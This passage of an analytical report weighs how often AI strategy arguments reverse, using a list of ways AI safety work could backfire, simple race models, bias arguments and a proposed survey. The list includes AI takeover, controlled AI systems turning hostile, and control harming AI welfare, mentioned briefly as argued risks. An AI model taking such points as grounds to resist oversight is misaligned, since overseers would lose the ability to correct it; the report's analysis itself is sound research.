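A month earlier, Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) listed eight downside risks that he takes seriously. He compiled it because he knew of no good list that covered AI safety broadly. He did not group the risks by cause. The grouping in the table is this report's, and other readers might place some items differently. "Modelled in part" means that a formal model reproduces something close to the harm.

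| Possible harm | Main mechanism | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation is badly designed, raises the risk of war, or centralises or spreads power too much | Effects on timelines and the number of projects | Modelled in part |
| Activists turn people against the cause | Responses, by the public and opponents | Argued |
| Preventing an AI takeover makes a worse human takeover more likely | Disputed goals | Argued |
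| Attempts to control AI systems make them hostile or less mentally healthy | Responses, by the AI systems | Argued |
| Control harms AI systems whose welfare matters | Disputed goals | Argued |
| Weak or misleading work creates a false sense of security | Long causal chains | Modelled in part |
| Growth and professionalisation erode the field's integrity | Long causal chains | Argued |
| Safety work speeds up AI, or helps to found new AI companies | Long causal chains | Modelled in part |

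The models relevant to three of these items are simplified races. Han and colleagues found that regulation can leave developers worse off when the risk is low and the race is short. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, partial progress on safety leads states to use a more dangerous version of a technology, though they have good reason to fear it less and nobody has misled them. In Gan's model, which bears on the last item, adding a third lab to the race raises the risk of catastrophe.

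None of the items is an observed reversal. Parts of some are documented, such as the role of people worried about AI safety in founding OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody has measured whether the total effect was harmful. Others probably could not have been observed yet, such as an AI system resenting its treatment over years, or a human takeover that safety research had made possible.

Near-zero-sum rivalry helps explain the new companies, but it is not the main mechanism of any item. It is central to an argument Schmied left out, which is that safety work slows only the careful developers. He considered this argument "somewhat falsified" and out of fashion, because Anthropic had taken the lead and people worried less about China overtaking the United States. But the argument still influenced decisions elsewhere in the field. Only four months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause,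 partly because it feared losing ground to less careful rivals.

Schmied left out four more items that he found implausible or unimportant, including the fear that stories about AI catastrophe might teach AI systems to behave badly. Readers then proposed others. One suggested that safety work could pass the safety community's flawed reasoning on to future AI systems, and could provoke somebody to violence. Another pointed out that safety work might delay great benefits if the dangers turn out to be slight. The list has from 8 to about 18 entries, depending on which omissions and additions one counts.

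That makes it a poor numerator for a reversal rate, and it has no denominator because it doesn't list the projects that might do these harms. A possible harm also isn't the same as a reversal. Schmied has thought about all eight and still guesses, at about 60 percent, that AI safety work has been good on balance, though he says the figure could easily change.

### Why a field can look worse than it is

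People search harder for reversals in some fields than in others. Imagine two fields with 100 proposals each, where people are wrong about whether 10 of them help or harm. In the first field, critics hunt for surprising objections. They catch 8 of the 10 mistakes, but their clever arguments also persuade people to reverse 9 of the 90 correct judgements. In the second, nobody searches much, so people correct 2 mistakes and wrongly reverse 1 correct judgement.

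The first field has 17 reversals and the second has 3, although they start equally wrong and end about equally wrong. The first ends with 11 mistakes (2 original and 9 new) and the second with 9 (8 original and 1 new). A field with more reversals therefore isn't necessarily harder or learning faster.

AI strategy probably resembles the first field. Many of its writers learned from Bostrom to look for considerations that would overturn a plan, and an essay that finds one is more interesting than an essay that confirms what everybody thought. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* lists this among the reasons to distrust our sample of arguments, since people may be more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting. The same bias could make past reversals unrepresentative, and so weaker evidence of how many are still to come.

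But West told Tremlett and DiGiovanni that the search for crucial considerations has slowed. In his early years in effective altruism, people talked a great deal about them and about "Cause X", a hypothetical cause more important than any they knew. Now they have "mostly just... stopped", and conference discussions sound to him like more precise versions of those in 2016. He sees many changes in the evidence but few in the list of hypotheses. Perhaps most of the important considerations are now known, or perhaps people have stopped looking. West allows that the movement may be bad at this kind of research, or that the big change hasn't come yet.

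AI strategy is also a young field, so it has a growing backlog of unsettled arguments. Today's medicine has had generations to test its ideas, so a better comparison would be nuclear strategy in its first two or three decades, when analysts were still working out whether defending a city was provocative.

A field can also seem to have few reversals because it is young. One reader of DiGiovanni's posts thought effective altruism was too young a movement to be a good place to look for them, and suggested going back a thousand years. The alchemists who developed gunpowder were seeking eternal life and presumably had no idea of guns. West replied that such examples are less persuasive than they look, because research on how long historical events keep their influence generally finds weaker effects than people imagine. He agreed that a failure to find sign flips so far doesn't rule out future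 ones. But gunpowder is a reversal in chemistry, and if such surprises appear in every field over long periods, they are no reason to single out AI.

People in older fields have also forgotten many of their discarded arguments. The worry that families wouldn't use free bed nets is still well known because economists ran a trial to test it. Other objections presumably came up in meetings and persuaded someone for a month, but nobody wrote them down. AI strategists do much of their debating on public websites that keep dated posts and comments, so even a brief change of mind can stay visible for years.

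An opposite bias arises because the people whose decisions matter most work in companies and governments that rarely publish their deliberations. A laboratory might plan to share a safety method, decide that this would help a careless rival, and change its mind again without telling anyone. Public debate could therefore understate how often decision-makers reverse themselves, while overstating how often writers do.

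### The case for AI strategy being unusual

DiGiovanni claims in *Cluelessness* that efforts to do good for everyone have "a worse history of sign-flipping considerations" than much simpler problems. That could easily be true, but he compares everyday decisions with all attempts to improve the far future, not just AI strategy. His claim doesn't show whether reversals are more common in AI strategy than in nuclear strategy or economic policy.

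A better argument is that AI strategy has more of the mechanisms that cause reversals. In the comparison with nuclear strategy, climate policy and global health, only AI strategy had every mechanism in a strong form. More mechanisms should create more chances for an argument to reverse a verdict, but they could also cancel one another or affect only a few proposals. The comparison therefore gives a reason to expect more reversals in AI strategy, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

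Three of the eight harms on Schmied's list are more specific to AI, because they depend on AI systems being able to take control, react to their treatment or have a welfare of their own. These are the danger of a worse human takeover, the hostility of controlled systems, and harm to the systems themselves. Even if these three are special to AI, the other five have clear counterparts in other fields. Campaigners provoke opposition, regulators misjudge rules, and a safety device can make its users careless.

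### The case against

The first reason to doubt that reversals are more common in AI strategy is the lack of clear examples. People in the field have eagerly searched for reversals for years, but nobody has produced one in AI that meets West's definition and is backed by measured outcomes. If AI strategy reversed itself far more often than other fields, a few such cases might have turned up by now. This argument is limited, though, because the outcomes that would settle most AI arguments haven't happened yet.

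Much of AI strategy is also stable. The experts GovAI surveyed agreed on a long list of basic practices. West thinks the considerations people discuss have barely changed in a decade. Even Karnofsky, who expects each new thought to pull his estimates towards one half, has kept working in AI safety. Opinion seems to change most often about a smaller set of contested actions, such as pauses, open releases, export controls and the founding of new companies. If the list in a fair comparison included everything the field does, from audits to incident reports, those actions might be a small share of it.

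The long dispute over missile defence in nuclear strategy also casts doubt on the idea that AI is exceptional. If people looked for argued reversals there as hard as they have in AI, they might find a similar number. It is much easier to believe that reversals are more common in AI strategy than in malaria control, because malaria researchers settled most of the serious worries with trials.

Argued reversals are probably more common in AI strategy than in fields where people share a goal and can run trials. There is no good evidence on whether they are more common than in nuclear strategy. Observed reversals are certainly more common in medicine, because only medicine has enough trials to produce them in large numbers.

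### A study that could measure the rate

The cheapest way to learn more would be to ask the 2022 survey's respondents about the same 53 goals again. The researchers could then count how many people had switched between favouring and opposing a goal, and ask what changed their minds. By asking separately how sure people were, they could work out the result under both West's rule and DiGiovanni's. For comparison, they could survey a matching panel of nuclear or climate experts over the same period, using a list of goals compiled in the same way.

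Such a study could detect only a large difference. Suppose the researchers count a goal as reversed when most of its panel changes sides, and treat the goals as independent. By the usual standards for false positives and false negatives, 53 goals in each field would be enough to distinguish a reversal rate of 10 percent from one of about 32 percent, but distinguishing 10 percent from 20 percent would take about 200 goals in each field. Many goals in AI governance depend on the same few assumptions about rivals and timelines, so one event could reverse several at once, and the study would need to be larger still.
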